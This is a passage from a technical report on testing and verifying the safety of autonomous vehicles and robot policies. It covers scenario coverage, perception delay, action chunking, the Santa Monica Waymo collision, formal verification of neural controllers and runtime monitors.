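To reduce this number, they first drop the previous advice and assume that the other aircraft flies level, which leaves 192,000 combinations. They then remove encounters that can't become near collisions because of how the aircraft move. A near collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, and their aircraft can climb or descend at up to 53.3 feet per second. With t seconds left, only aircraft that start within 100 + 53.3t feet of each other vertically can come that close. At ten seconds the limit is 633 feet, so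 an aircraft 1,000 feet above is no threat. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, which leaves 76,416 combinations.

Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations, which covered 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6%. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure is unsurprising, but it shows how little a large volume of data may cover. The method also lists the missing combinations, which testers can turn into new scenarios.

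Stefani and colleagues' claim that they discard no safety-relevant combination holds only for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. Most of the reduction in combinations comes from the first step, which cuts their number by a factor of 288. Allowing the other aircraft to climb or descend would multiply the work by about 32, before any combinations are ruled out.

Driving involves many conditions. Ten of them, each divided into five bins, have 9.8 million combinations, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Instead of testing every combination, testers can require every pair of bins from different conditions to occur together at least once. For ten conditions, a few dozen well-chosen scenarios are enough, because each scenario tests 45 pairs. But these scenarios will miss most failures that require three conditions together. Wider bins also reduce the number of combinations, but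 a single bin for low sun might then include both harmless angles and the narrow range that blinds the camera.

Complete coverage would show only that testers had tried each combination. At 95% confidence, one clean run of a combination rules out only failure probabilities above 95%. By the rule of three, lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs per combination, or about 23 million for all 76,416. Coverage also includes only the listed conditions. If the list had bins for rainfall but none for the depth of standing water, a fleet could reach 100% coverage without being tested in a flood.

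### Patterns chosen to mislead

An attacker can expose a car to adversarial patterns, which are changes in appearance chosen because the car's perception network handles them badly. Researchers have shown that stickers on a road sign can make a network misread it, and that a printed pattern on clothing can make a detector miss the person wearing it.

An ordinary failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate attacks. If one pattern in a billion fools the detector, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly, possibly against every car with the same software. But causing a crash is harder than fooling a detector in a single photograph, because the pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, and the car's lidar or map data may conflict with the camera's. To assess the risk, testers have to search for such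 patterns deliberately and try them on the whole car.

### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

Huang and colleagues provide good evidence that more varied training data can solve a known problem, the failure of policies when the camera is moved. They trained a policy on 338,575 pairs of images showing the same moments of each task from many camera positions. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 16.8% to 79.8%, and its success rate with the usual camera didn't fall. They then added a training objective that rewards the policy for planning the same action from two views of the same moment, which raised the success rate with moved cameras to 87.2%. On the real robot with new camera positions, the same objective raised the number of successful rollouts from 48 to 67 out of 90.

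Waymo's low rate of injury crashes in Atlanta, where it initially had little local data, also supports the optimistic view that a policy doesn't need to have seen every street if it has learned from enough different ones.

The main weakness of the camera result is that the training and test cameras came from the same range of positions. When Huang and colleagues left parts of that range out of training, the added objective still helped with most kinds of unfamiliar position. But when they trained with cameras raised by 0 and 8 degrees and tested at 15 degrees, training with the objective did worse than ordinary training on the same images. Variety in one respect doesn't guarantee robustness in another, and developers can vary only the conditions they think of. More data also can't help a robot that has to grasp something its camera can't see.

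How much more data would help also depends on how many rare situations there are. Statisticians estimate the chance that the next trip will bring a new kind of situation by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trips. If a fleet has made a million trips and met 200 kinds of situation only once, the chance is about 1 in 5,000. If new kinds keep turning up, so that after ten million trips the number seen once has grown to 1,000, the chance is 1 in 10,000, and ten times the data has only halved it. If the number has instead fallen to 20, the chance is 1 in 500,000. Optimists and sceptics about data in effect disagree about which case is closer to the truth, and no driverless-car company has published the counts that would settle it.

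A company that relies on data from its own fleet also can't learn from a new kind of situation until one of its cars has encountered it. In San Antonio, the result was the loss of an empty car, but the first encounter with another gap in the data could harm a pedestrian.

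## How does delay affect safety?

Even a car that recognises every hazard can react too late. The braking car travels at 15 m/s and needs 14.2 metres to stop once its brakes are fully on. If an obstacle comes into view 16 metres away, perhaps from behind a parked lorry, the car has only 1.8 metres in which to detect it and apply the brakes fully, a distance it covers in 0.12 seconds at that speed.

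If 0.1 seconds pass before the brakes take hold, the car covers 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 metres in that time. That leaves 14.5 metres, so it stops 0.3 metres short of the obstacle. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it covers 4.5 metres and has only 11.5 left. Its speed on reaching the obstacle is then

√(15² − 2 × 7.93 × 11.5) = √42.6 = 6.5 m/s,

or 23 km/h. The longest delay that avoids a collision is (16 − 14.2) / 15 = 0.12 seconds. Small overruns do more harm than one might expect, because the impact speed grows with the square root of the overrun. At 0.15 seconds, the car already hits the obstacle at 2.6 m/s.

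### Where the time goes

A latency budget divides the longest acceptable delay among the stages from sensing an obstacle to applying the brakes. The figures in this example are invented, and 20 milliseconds (ms) would be quick for a hydraulic brake.

| Stage | What takes time | Typical run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Waiting for the next image | 25 ms | 50 ms |
| Inference | Running the perception network | 40 ms | 120 ms |
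| Planning | Choosing to brake | 10 ms | 60 ms |
| Communication | Passing messages between computers | 5 ms | 30 ms |
| Actuation | Building up force in the brakes | 20 ms | 40 ms |
| Total | | 100 ms | 300 ms |

An end-to-end system merges inference and planning. If a monitor has to approve each action, its time comes out of the same budget.

The average delay is a poor guide to safety. Suppose the car's delay is 0.1 seconds in 99 of 100 approaches and 0.3 seconds in the other one. The average is 0.102 seconds, well within the limit, but the car hits the obstacle once in every 100 approaches. A car whose delay is always 0.11 seconds has a higher average but never hits the obstacle.

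Different stages also tend to run slowly at the same time. A crowded street can give the perception software more objects to track and the planner more paths to compare, and it is where somebody is most likely to step out. Remote help can also slow down when demand is high. At a dark traffic light, a Waymo car may ask remote staff to confirm that it can cross, and it waits for the answer. Waymo told California's regulator that during a blackout on 20 December 2025, these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and responses took longer. An average from ordinary days would not have predicted the wait, although a stationary car cannot miss a braking deadline.

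### Scoring a prediction when it arrives

Ordinary accuracy tests ignore delay because they compare each output with the image it came from, however long the network took. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) proposed streaming evaluation, which at every moment compares the latest available output with the current state of the world.

Suppose a car is moving at 15 metres per second. One detector takes 50 ms per image and misjudges distance by up to 0.5 metres, while another takes 200 ms and is never off by more than 0.1 metres. The slow detector would do better on an ordinary accuracy test, which ignores delay. Each detector starts on a fresh image as soon as it finishes the last one. The fast detector's output is therefore 50 ms old when it arrives and 100 ms old when the next one replaces it, by which time the car has moved 1.5 metres. The slow detector's output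 is between 200 and 400 ms old, and in 400 ms the car moves 6 metres. Adding each detector's own error to the distance the car has moved gives a maximum error of 2 metres for the fast detector and 6.1 metres for the slow one.

Developers can correct for some of this error by subtracting the distance the car has travelled since the image was taken. For a stationary obstacle, this removes nearly all of the error caused by delay, and the slow detector again performs better. The correction is less reliable for a pedestrian, who may change direction, and it doesn't help with an obstacle that was not yet in the image. The slow detector can take 400 ms to report a new obstacle, but the braking car has only 120 ms available.

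A streaming test can still run on recorded data, where the car's late reactions don't change what happens next. To measure the effects of those reactions, a simulator has to keep advancing the scene while the policy computes. If it pauses until the policy outputs an action, the delay has no effect in the test.

### Robots that plan several actions at once

Many VLAs are too slow to choose each movement separately. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give timings for two. π0 is meant to control a robot 50 times a second, which allows 20 ms per action, but the first stage of its computation alone takes 46 ms on a fast graphics card. If the model runs on a separate computer, a wired network adds 13 ms in perfect conditions. OpenVLA, a larger model, still took 321 ms after other researchers had optimised it for speed.

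Robots with slow policies usually rely on action chunking, in which the policy outputs several future actions at once. The robot carries out part of the chunk while the policy computes the next, so it can move without pausing, but it is acting on old observations. Suppose each chunk covers one second of movement, and the policy receives a new image every 0.5 seconds and needs 0.3 seconds to respond to it. If a person's hand enters the scene just after one image, it first appears in the next image 0.5 seconds later, and the arm reacts 0.3 seconds after that. In those 0.8 seconds, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 40 centimetres with no visible hesitation.

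Looking more often shortens reaction time but creates more joins between chunks, where plans can conflict. For example, the current chunk may take the arm above an obstacle and the new one below it. Switching abruptly would jerk the arm, and averaging the two plans could steer it into the obstacle. If the robot instead pauses between chunks, it moves differently from the demonstrations it learned from.

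Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It borrows from inpainting, a technique that fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. It works with policies that start from random numbers and refine them in steps into a list of actions. At each step, the method pulls the new actions towards the ones already planned. Let H be the number of actions in a chunk, d the number the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and s the number it carries out between one computation and the next. The first d actions have a weight of 1, because it is too late to change them. The last s have a weight of 0, because the old chunk does not reach that far. For an action i in between, counting from zero, the weight is

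c(e^c − 1) / (e − 1), where c = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1).

With H = 16, s = 5 and d = 4, the fifth action has a weight of 0.71, the eighth 0.19 and the eleventh 0.01. The new plan therefore follows the old one closely at first and can depart from it later. This keeps the movement smooth but probably weakens the first few responses to something new.

Black and colleagues tested the method on six real tasks for a two-armed robot and on 12 fast-moving simulated tasks, which they built because the scenes in standard benchmarks hardly change while a policy computes. The real robot could light a match even when the delay exceeded 300 ms, which was over 30% of the time covered by each chunk of actions. It also made the same movements 20% faster than when it paused for each chunk. These results are good evidence that a robot can move precisely despite delay, but weaker evidence about safety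 around people, because a match, unlike a person, doesn't move on its own while the robot computes.

Later work has the same limitation. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) explicitly notes that a continuous stream of actions is separate from how quickly the robot reacts. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) excludes the time needed to obtain the camera image from its definition of delay, so the robot's full latency is longer than the figure it uses. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), one pass through the model takes about 170 ms, and the main experiments add idle time to bring every delay to 267 ms. This makes the comparison between methods fair but removes the occasional slow run. Sawada and Kasahara's benchmark combines delay in the arm's response with other movement errors, so it can't show how much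 harm the delay alone causes.

Slow computations can disrupt real-time chunking because it has to predict each delay from recent ones. If a computation takes longer than predicted, the robot keeps following old actions that the new chunk did not have to match, and the jerk can return. If the robot finishes the old chunk before the computation ends, it has no actions left.

### Guaranteeing a deadline

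Engineers who build flight controls or airbags use worst-case execution time analysis to calculate an upper limit on how long a program can take to run. They first find the longest path through the program, which requires a limit on every loop. Suppose a planner needs 5 ms plus at most 0.5 ms for each nearby object. If it considers at most 50 objects, it needs no more than 30 ms. Without that cap, its running time would have no upper limit. The cap also affects safety, because the planner will ignore any objects beyond the first 50. The engineers then add the worst delays the hardware can cause, for example when data are not in the processor's fast memory.

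Timing the program many times is easier, but it may not reveal the slowest possible run. If 3 million runs all finish on time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about one run in a million is late. A car that makes 20 decisions a second completes that many runs in about 42 hours, far less time than it takes to show that crashes are rare. The result applies only to conditions like those of the test, and a program timed on quiet roads may take longer to run in a crowd.

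The delay of a fixed-size neural network is in one way easier to analyse than that of an ordinary program, because most such networks perform the same calculations for every image. But they usually run on graphics processors, and the manufacturers publish little about how these processors schedule their work. The delay is much harder to analyse when a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, because the length of the reasoning varies. If each word takes 20 ms, ten words take 0.2 seconds and a hundred take 2 seconds, during which the braking car travels 30 metres. Developers can limit the number of words, but the model may then reach the limit before it has chosen an action, so the system needs a safe action ready. XPENG's second-generation driving system avoids this problem because it has no language step.

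When a model runs remotely over a public network, analyzing the program cannot establish a maximum network delay, so the system needs a deadline after which a local controller acts without waiting for the model. Remote staff add their own response times. After a Waymo car struck a child in January 2026, federal investigators asked the company about delays in its remote assistance, but the public version of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank.

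### The Santa Monica collision

The collision happened on 23 January at about 8:30 am, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queued at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed the road between it and the large SUV ahead. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

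According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked as hard as the car in the braking example, this difference means the human started braking 0.27 seconds later than the car. The lower speed matters a great deal to a pedestrian because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

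Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison starts too late. Waymo's model covers a driver's response once the child is visible, but not whether a careful driver would already have slowed down for a school at drop-off time, when children are likely to run out. Koopman also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

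Waymo's figures support him. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, in this case at least 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car going 15.9 mph or less would have stopped in time if the girl had appeared at the same distance. Driving just over 1 mph slower would have helped her more than the 0.27 seconds. Similarly, the braking car can avoid its obstacle despite a 0.3-second delay if it approaches at 13.7 m/s instead of 15.

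The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before. The published figures don't establish this. Under the same braking assumption, the car began to brake about 9 metres past the end of the zone, so it could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph before braking by accelerating gently, at 0.7 m/s².

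In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a new reference model, developed with Delft University of Technology, that also covers how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids it early. Koopman had found this missing, but Waymo did not include a result for the Santa Monica collision in its announcement. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academic researchers could try to produce one. They would need to know what was visible before the girl appeared, and Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, has called on Waymo to release its video.

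No regulator has published a conclusion. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account in March. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had shown appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. A Reuters report in The Straits Times on 9 November, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned that investigation but gave no outcome.

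## What can be proved mathematically?

Tests check a finite number of cases and can miss failures in the others. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every allowed input. The proof covers only the model, so how well it applies to a real car depends on how closely the model matches the car. The camera is the hardest part to model.

### Bounding one network

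Most of these proofs use bound propagation, which takes a whole range of inputs and calculates a range that the network's output can't leave. Consider a tiny network with one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1), y = a − b.

Suppose a network computes a braking command y from an input x between 0 and 2, where y = 0 means no braking and y = 1 means full braking. The command equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range is 0 to 1. Nobody can read off the true range of a network with thousands of neurons this way, so a verification program works through the network layer by layer. In this example, the network computes y as a − b, where a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1). The program finds that a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and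 1. From these ranges alone, it can conclude only that y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are sound, because the output never leaves them, but loose, at three times the width of the true range. The upper bound combines a = 2, which requires x = 2, with b = 0, which requires x to be at most 1. The network would meet a requirement that the command never exceed 1.6, but these bounds couldn't prove it.

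One remedy is to split the problem into smaller ones and bound each separately.

| Input x | a | b | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The command can't exceed 1.5 in any of the four pieces, which proves that the requirement holds. But the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten inputs split into four pieces each give about a million combinations, and the 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 image give about 10^616.

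Another remedy is to track how each neuron depends on x. Between 0 and 2, a is equal to x, while b is never below x − 1 and never above x/2. The command y is therefore at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. This gives the exact range without any splitting, but only with the right line below b. The bound b ≥ 0 is also true, but it only shows that y is at most 2. Verification programs search for good lines and split the problem where no line is tight enough. They can also treat a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately, but n undecided neurons can have up to 2^n combinations.

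### Closing the loop

A car makes many decisions in a row, so a proof about one decision is not enough. The verifier needs the reachable set, which contains all the states that the system can enter from a given set of starting states. It usually can't calculate this set exactly, so it calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it, by repeating these operations at every time step:

1. Bound the images that the camera could produce from the current set of states.
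2. Bound the actions that the policy could choose for those images.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound the next states.
4. Check whether any of those states is unsafe.

If the set never includes an unsafe state, every starting state is safe for the period covered. If it does, the system may be able to fail, or the bounds may be too loose.

Suppose the braking car is between 30 and 30.6 metres from the obstacle and is travelling at 15 to 15.3 m/s, and the bounds on the images are so loose that the braking command could be anything from 0 to 1. After one step of 0.05 seconds, the car's speed could be anywhere from 14.60 to 15.17 m/s, so the width of the range has grown from 0.3 to 0.57 m/s. After a second of equally loose steps, the range would be 5.7 m/s wide. The wider range of states also allows a wider range of images, which loosens the bounds on the next action.

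Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identify two sources of this looseness. The first arises within each step, when the verifier reduces the possible commands to a single interval. A controller may brake harder when the obstacle is closer, but the verifier then has to allow for the closest car braking the least. The second arises between steps. An earlier method by Katz and colleagues stored the reachable states as whole grid cells, so it rounded the set up after every step. In Cai and colleagues' illustration, the true set after two steps would fit into fewer than three cells, but the older method counts nine as reachable.

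One method joins the image generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, and then joins several time steps into a larger one. The verifier can then track how the actions depend on the states, and it rounds less often. In a test on the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline, and a network estimates its position and heading from images of just 8 by 16 pixels. The older method computed a set of states in which the aircraft eventually settles that was 175% larger. But joining more steps makes the network larger and harder to analyse, which limits how many can be joined.

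Splitting the starting states into smaller cells also helps, if the verifier splits them in the right place. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish mixed cells, which contain both safe and unsafe starting states, from loose cells, which the verifier could settle with tighter bounds. They use quick simulations to split mixed cells along the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe states, and loose cells along whichever dimension most affects the controller's actions. On CartPole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole, this reduced the undecided share of starting states from 21.88% to 8.18% in the same computing time.

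### No formula for the camera

The first of the four operations is the main obstacle, because no formula specifies which images a real camera could produce in a given state. Researchers work around this in three ways, each requiring a different assumption.

A perception surrogate is a small generative model that replaces the camera in the proof by mapping each state to possible images. The early ones were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Besides the state, a GAN takes a few extra numbers, called latents, that vary the image. The theorem states that the system stays safe for every starting state in a given set and every allowed latent value. This guarantee holds for the real system only if, in every state the system can reach, the surrogate can produce every image that the camera could, or at least one that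 leads to the same action. The equations of motion must also be right.

Researchers disagree about how to handle the latents. In a GAN they have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof covers. Geng and colleagues leave them out and generate a single image for each state, which made their bounds on the safety margin between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But their theorem assumes that the camera always produces the same image from the same place, which is false whenever the light changes. Akinwande and colleagues use a world model whose only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so it is clear which conditions their proof covers, although these don't include all weather.

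Perception contracts avoid images altogether. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a rule M that assigns a set of permitted estimates, M(x), to each true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state in a chosen region and every environment in a chosen range, the real perception system's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system meets its safety requirement whenever every estimate is one that M permits.

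If both conditions hold and the region includes every state the system can reach, the theorem implies that the system is safe in those environments.

Proving the braking car safe under a contract takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the car approaches an obstacle at 15 m/s from far away and brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is 16 metres or less. The contract is that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 1 metre. For every image taken within 15 metres of the obstacle, the estimate is at most 16 metres, so the car brakes fully. The car moves at most 0.75 metres between images, so it takes the first image within that range more than 14.25 metres from the obstacle. It needs 14.2 metres to stop, so it always stops in time, however complicated the perception network is.

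This proves correctness but not conformance, which engineers can only estimate by comparing the network's estimates with known true states. If a share p̂ of n random samples conforms to a contract fixed in advance, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

At 95% confidence, about 15,000 samples reduce the uncertainty to one percentage point. If every sample conforms, 300 are enough to show, by the rule of three, that p is at least 99%. But at 20 images a second, 99% conformance still allows a violation every five seconds on average, and the theorem allows none. Li and colleagues' algorithm also uses the same samples to fit the contract and to estimate conformance, so strictly speaking the formula requires a fresh set. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Mitra accordingly calls the result for the network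 a "statistical guarantee".

With contracts, engineers only have to sample the network's estimates, not analyse the network itself. Li and colleagues applied them to an automated landing system whose perception they describe as far too complex for network verification tools. Their algorithm starts with a broad range of lighting conditions and narrows it until the proof succeeds or a counterexample turns up. It found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. When the proof succeeds, the remaining range is in effect an operational design domain backed by a proof, provided that the network conforms to the contract.

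For very simple scenes, engineers can write down a formula for the image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides a picture into separate parts, such as the two links of a swinging arm. It calculates how each part's pixels change as the part rotates or moves, then combines the results into bounds on the whole image. These bounds are guaranteed to contain every image the formula can produce. The paper's theorem assumes that the real image follows the formula, that the scene divides into parts with known shapes and movements, and that the equations of motion are known.

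Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, and bounding the images took at most 26 seconds. The bounds were looser further into the future, and mostly looser at higher resolution. Mitra and colleagues describe another geometric method, which builds a road scene out of triangles. It took about an hour for scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, and a real street would need far more edges. The approach is more promising for runways, which have a known shape and few objects on them.

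### The emergency-braking proofs

Akinwande and colleagues applied the surrogate approach to this report's example car. The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 metres from the obstacle and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. The benchmark divides them into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. A cell is proved safe if the car stops short of the obstacle from every state in it, whichever 32-by-32-pixel images the surrogate produces. It is falsified if at least one state in it leads to a collision.

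| | Grayscale, Cai and colleagues | Grayscale, Akinwande and colleagues | Colour, Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Falsified | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Still open | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure begins with the step that takes the least computation, simulating 5,000 random starts in each cell to look for collisions. It then bounds the reachable set for the remaining cells and splits a cell into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose. Where that fails, it also works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step contain none of those states, the cell is safe. This backward analysis accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 grayscale cells proved safe. It probably helps because the forward and backward calculations each cover only part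 of the approach, so their bounds loosen less.

The 1,043 GPU-hours equal 43 days on a single graphics processor. The last fifth of the cells took about 880 of those hours. On the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues had so far analysed only three of the open cells, and they estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The controller fails in over a third of the cells, but no controller could make most of those cells safe. At 30 m/s, the car needs 56.7 metres to stop even if it brakes fully from the first moment, so no controller could stop it in time from 50 metres away. With the benchmark's constants and time steps, about 3,300 of the 3,464 falsified grayscale cells contain at least one state from which full braking can't stop the car in time. Only about 150 failures are therefore due to perception or the controller, and the proof covers about 98% of the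 cells that a controller could have made safe.

However, the complete result is for the less realistic surrogate. The grayscale images come from a GAN that reproduces a scene's average brightness but loses its structure. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its images score 0.449 against frames from a driving simulator, while the colour world model scores 0.823. The GAN's latents also range only from −0.01 to 0.01, compared with −0.8 to 0.8 in the taxiing benchmark, so the proof probably covers little variation between images.

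To obtain the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the original benchmark's perception network, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional network. Attention lets each part of an image influence how the network processes every other part, which makes it harder to bound than convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels. To measure the drawback of this change, they gave three perception networks 10 GPU-hours each.

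| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original-size attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network was by far the hardest to verify. This matters beyond the benchmark because the vision-language-action models (VLAs) that now control many robots consist largely of attention layers.

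Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their world model only on simulated images, and they state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They also don't claim that their bounds hold despite rounding errors. Their result therefore almost completely answers a question about a simulated car, but an engineer would still have to measure how far it applies to a real one.

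### Steering between tested conditions

A narrower proof can still be useful if it covers conditions that a test programme skipped. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small end-to-end steering networks on a simulated highway and a simulated urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. They wanted to know how the networks would steer in intermediate conditions, such as any fog lighter than the fog they had simulated.

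They recorded a clear image and a foggy image from exactly the same position and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has to handle one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces and, for each piece, bounds how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. It does this at positions all along the route and averages the results.

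To decide how much deviation is too much, Ghalan and colleagues used a simple model of a car. A steering error of Δ radians held for T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by v²T²Δ / (2L). Their car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the largest acceptable error is

2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians,

or 0.84 degrees. They chose 1.85 seconds by observing when cars on the simulated highway began to leave their lane, so this step is an empirical fit and not part of the proof.

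Excluding clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition, there are 12 combinations of network, road and condition. The verifier certified five, and the simulated car stayed in its lane in all five, although in one it used up the whole margin. The car left its lane in five of the other seven. The two exceptions were fog and night on the arterial road with the network trained on all conditions. In those cases, no single strength of fog or darkness pushed the average deviation past the limit, but strengths that varied from place to place did. The bound covers all such patterns. With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, there would be 10^133 of them, but each calculation took only a few minutes.

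Ghalan and colleagues also claim, less convincingly, to have found failures hidden between the tested conditions. On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average deviation was 0.69 of the limit in full fog but 1.01 at a fog strength of 0.41. They conclude that the intermediate strength explains why the car left its lane, but the car did so in full fog, where the average was acceptable. A more likely explanation is that errors to the left and right cancelled out in the average over the whole route. The car may also have drifted to positions from which nobody had recorded an image, which the proof doesn't cover. No one has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

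A half-and-half blend also might not affect the network as thinner fog would. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog but abandoned it because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's fog. They left out rain because the simulator renders it with a random element, which a blend of two images can't represent.

### Small proofs and large networks

The four steering networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, and the convolutional network in the colour braking proof has 98,000 parameters. UniVLA, one of the robot policies tested in unfamiliar conditions, has 7.5 billion parameters, more than 75,000 times as many as the convolutional network. Mitra and colleagues say networks of this size rule out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art systems. But the tools have improved quickly. According to Cai and colleagues, the networks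 in a 2023 competition for verifying neural controllers generally had only a few dozen neurons.

Ghalan and colleagues avoid verifying a large network by training a small one to copy it and verifying the copy. This helps only if the developer puts the copy in the car, and a small network may drive worse. They trained sixteen more copies for all the conditions on the arterial road, and none passed a stricter driving test.

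A proof applies to one set of weights, so each new version of a network in principle needs a new proof. Mitra and colleagues list the transfer of proofs between versions as an open problem. With a contract, the proof of correctness doesn't depend on the network, so engineers only have to measure conformance again after an update. Developers can also leave the large network unverified and verify a much simpler backup controller that takes over in an emergency.

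### The case for probabilistic guarantees

No one can prove that a car in ordinary traffic will never crash, because some crashes are unavoidable, such as those from the hopeless cells of the braking benchmark. He and colleagues would therefore settle for a proof that the failure rate is below a limit θ.

One proposal is to use formal verification where it works and statistics elsewhere. Engineers prove that no failure occurs in a set of scenarios Ω, then statistically bound the risk from all other scenarios. This can greatly reduce testing. Suppose the limit is one crash in a million approaches to an obstacle. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone takes 3 million crash-free runs. If a proof covers 99% of approaches, the crash rate in the remaining 1% only has to be below 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 crash-free runs to show. But the saving depends on knowing what share of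 real approaches falls outside the proof. If it is 2% rather than 1%, the same tests only support a limit of two crashes in a million.

He and colleagues show that the total risk is below θ if the following quantities add up to less than θ:

- the failure rate in simulated scenarios outside Ω;
- the sampling error of that rate;
- the error from differences between the simulated and the real system;
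- the error from differences between the simulated and the real environment.

Standard statistics can bound the sampling error, but nobody has a general method for bounding the last two. He and colleagues acknowledge this and present their proposal as a research programme. An absolute proof also covers inputs that an attacker chooses, which a failure rate does not.

Some probabilistic proofs exist for the taxiing aircraft. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that measures how often the perception network mistakes one position for another and turns these frequencies into probabilities. A program combines them with the aircraft's movements and calculates the probability that it ever leaves the taxiway. The calculation assumes that the measurements were taken in representative conditions. In its simple form, it also assumes that an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more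 likely.

The second assumption can change the answer enormously. The braking car's detector misses the obstacle in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row, starting from a given image, is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. But if low sun blinds the camera for half a second at the critical moment in one of every thousand approaches, the probability is at least one in a thousand.

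## Can monitors and backup controllers limit the harm?

Engineers who can't prove a policy safe can use runtime assurance, which adds a simple safeguard that takes over before an accident becomes unavoidable. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a runtime monitor watches the policy and hands control to a trusted backup controller when necessary. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the policy's job. For example, a car's backup only has to prevent a crash, not reach the destination.

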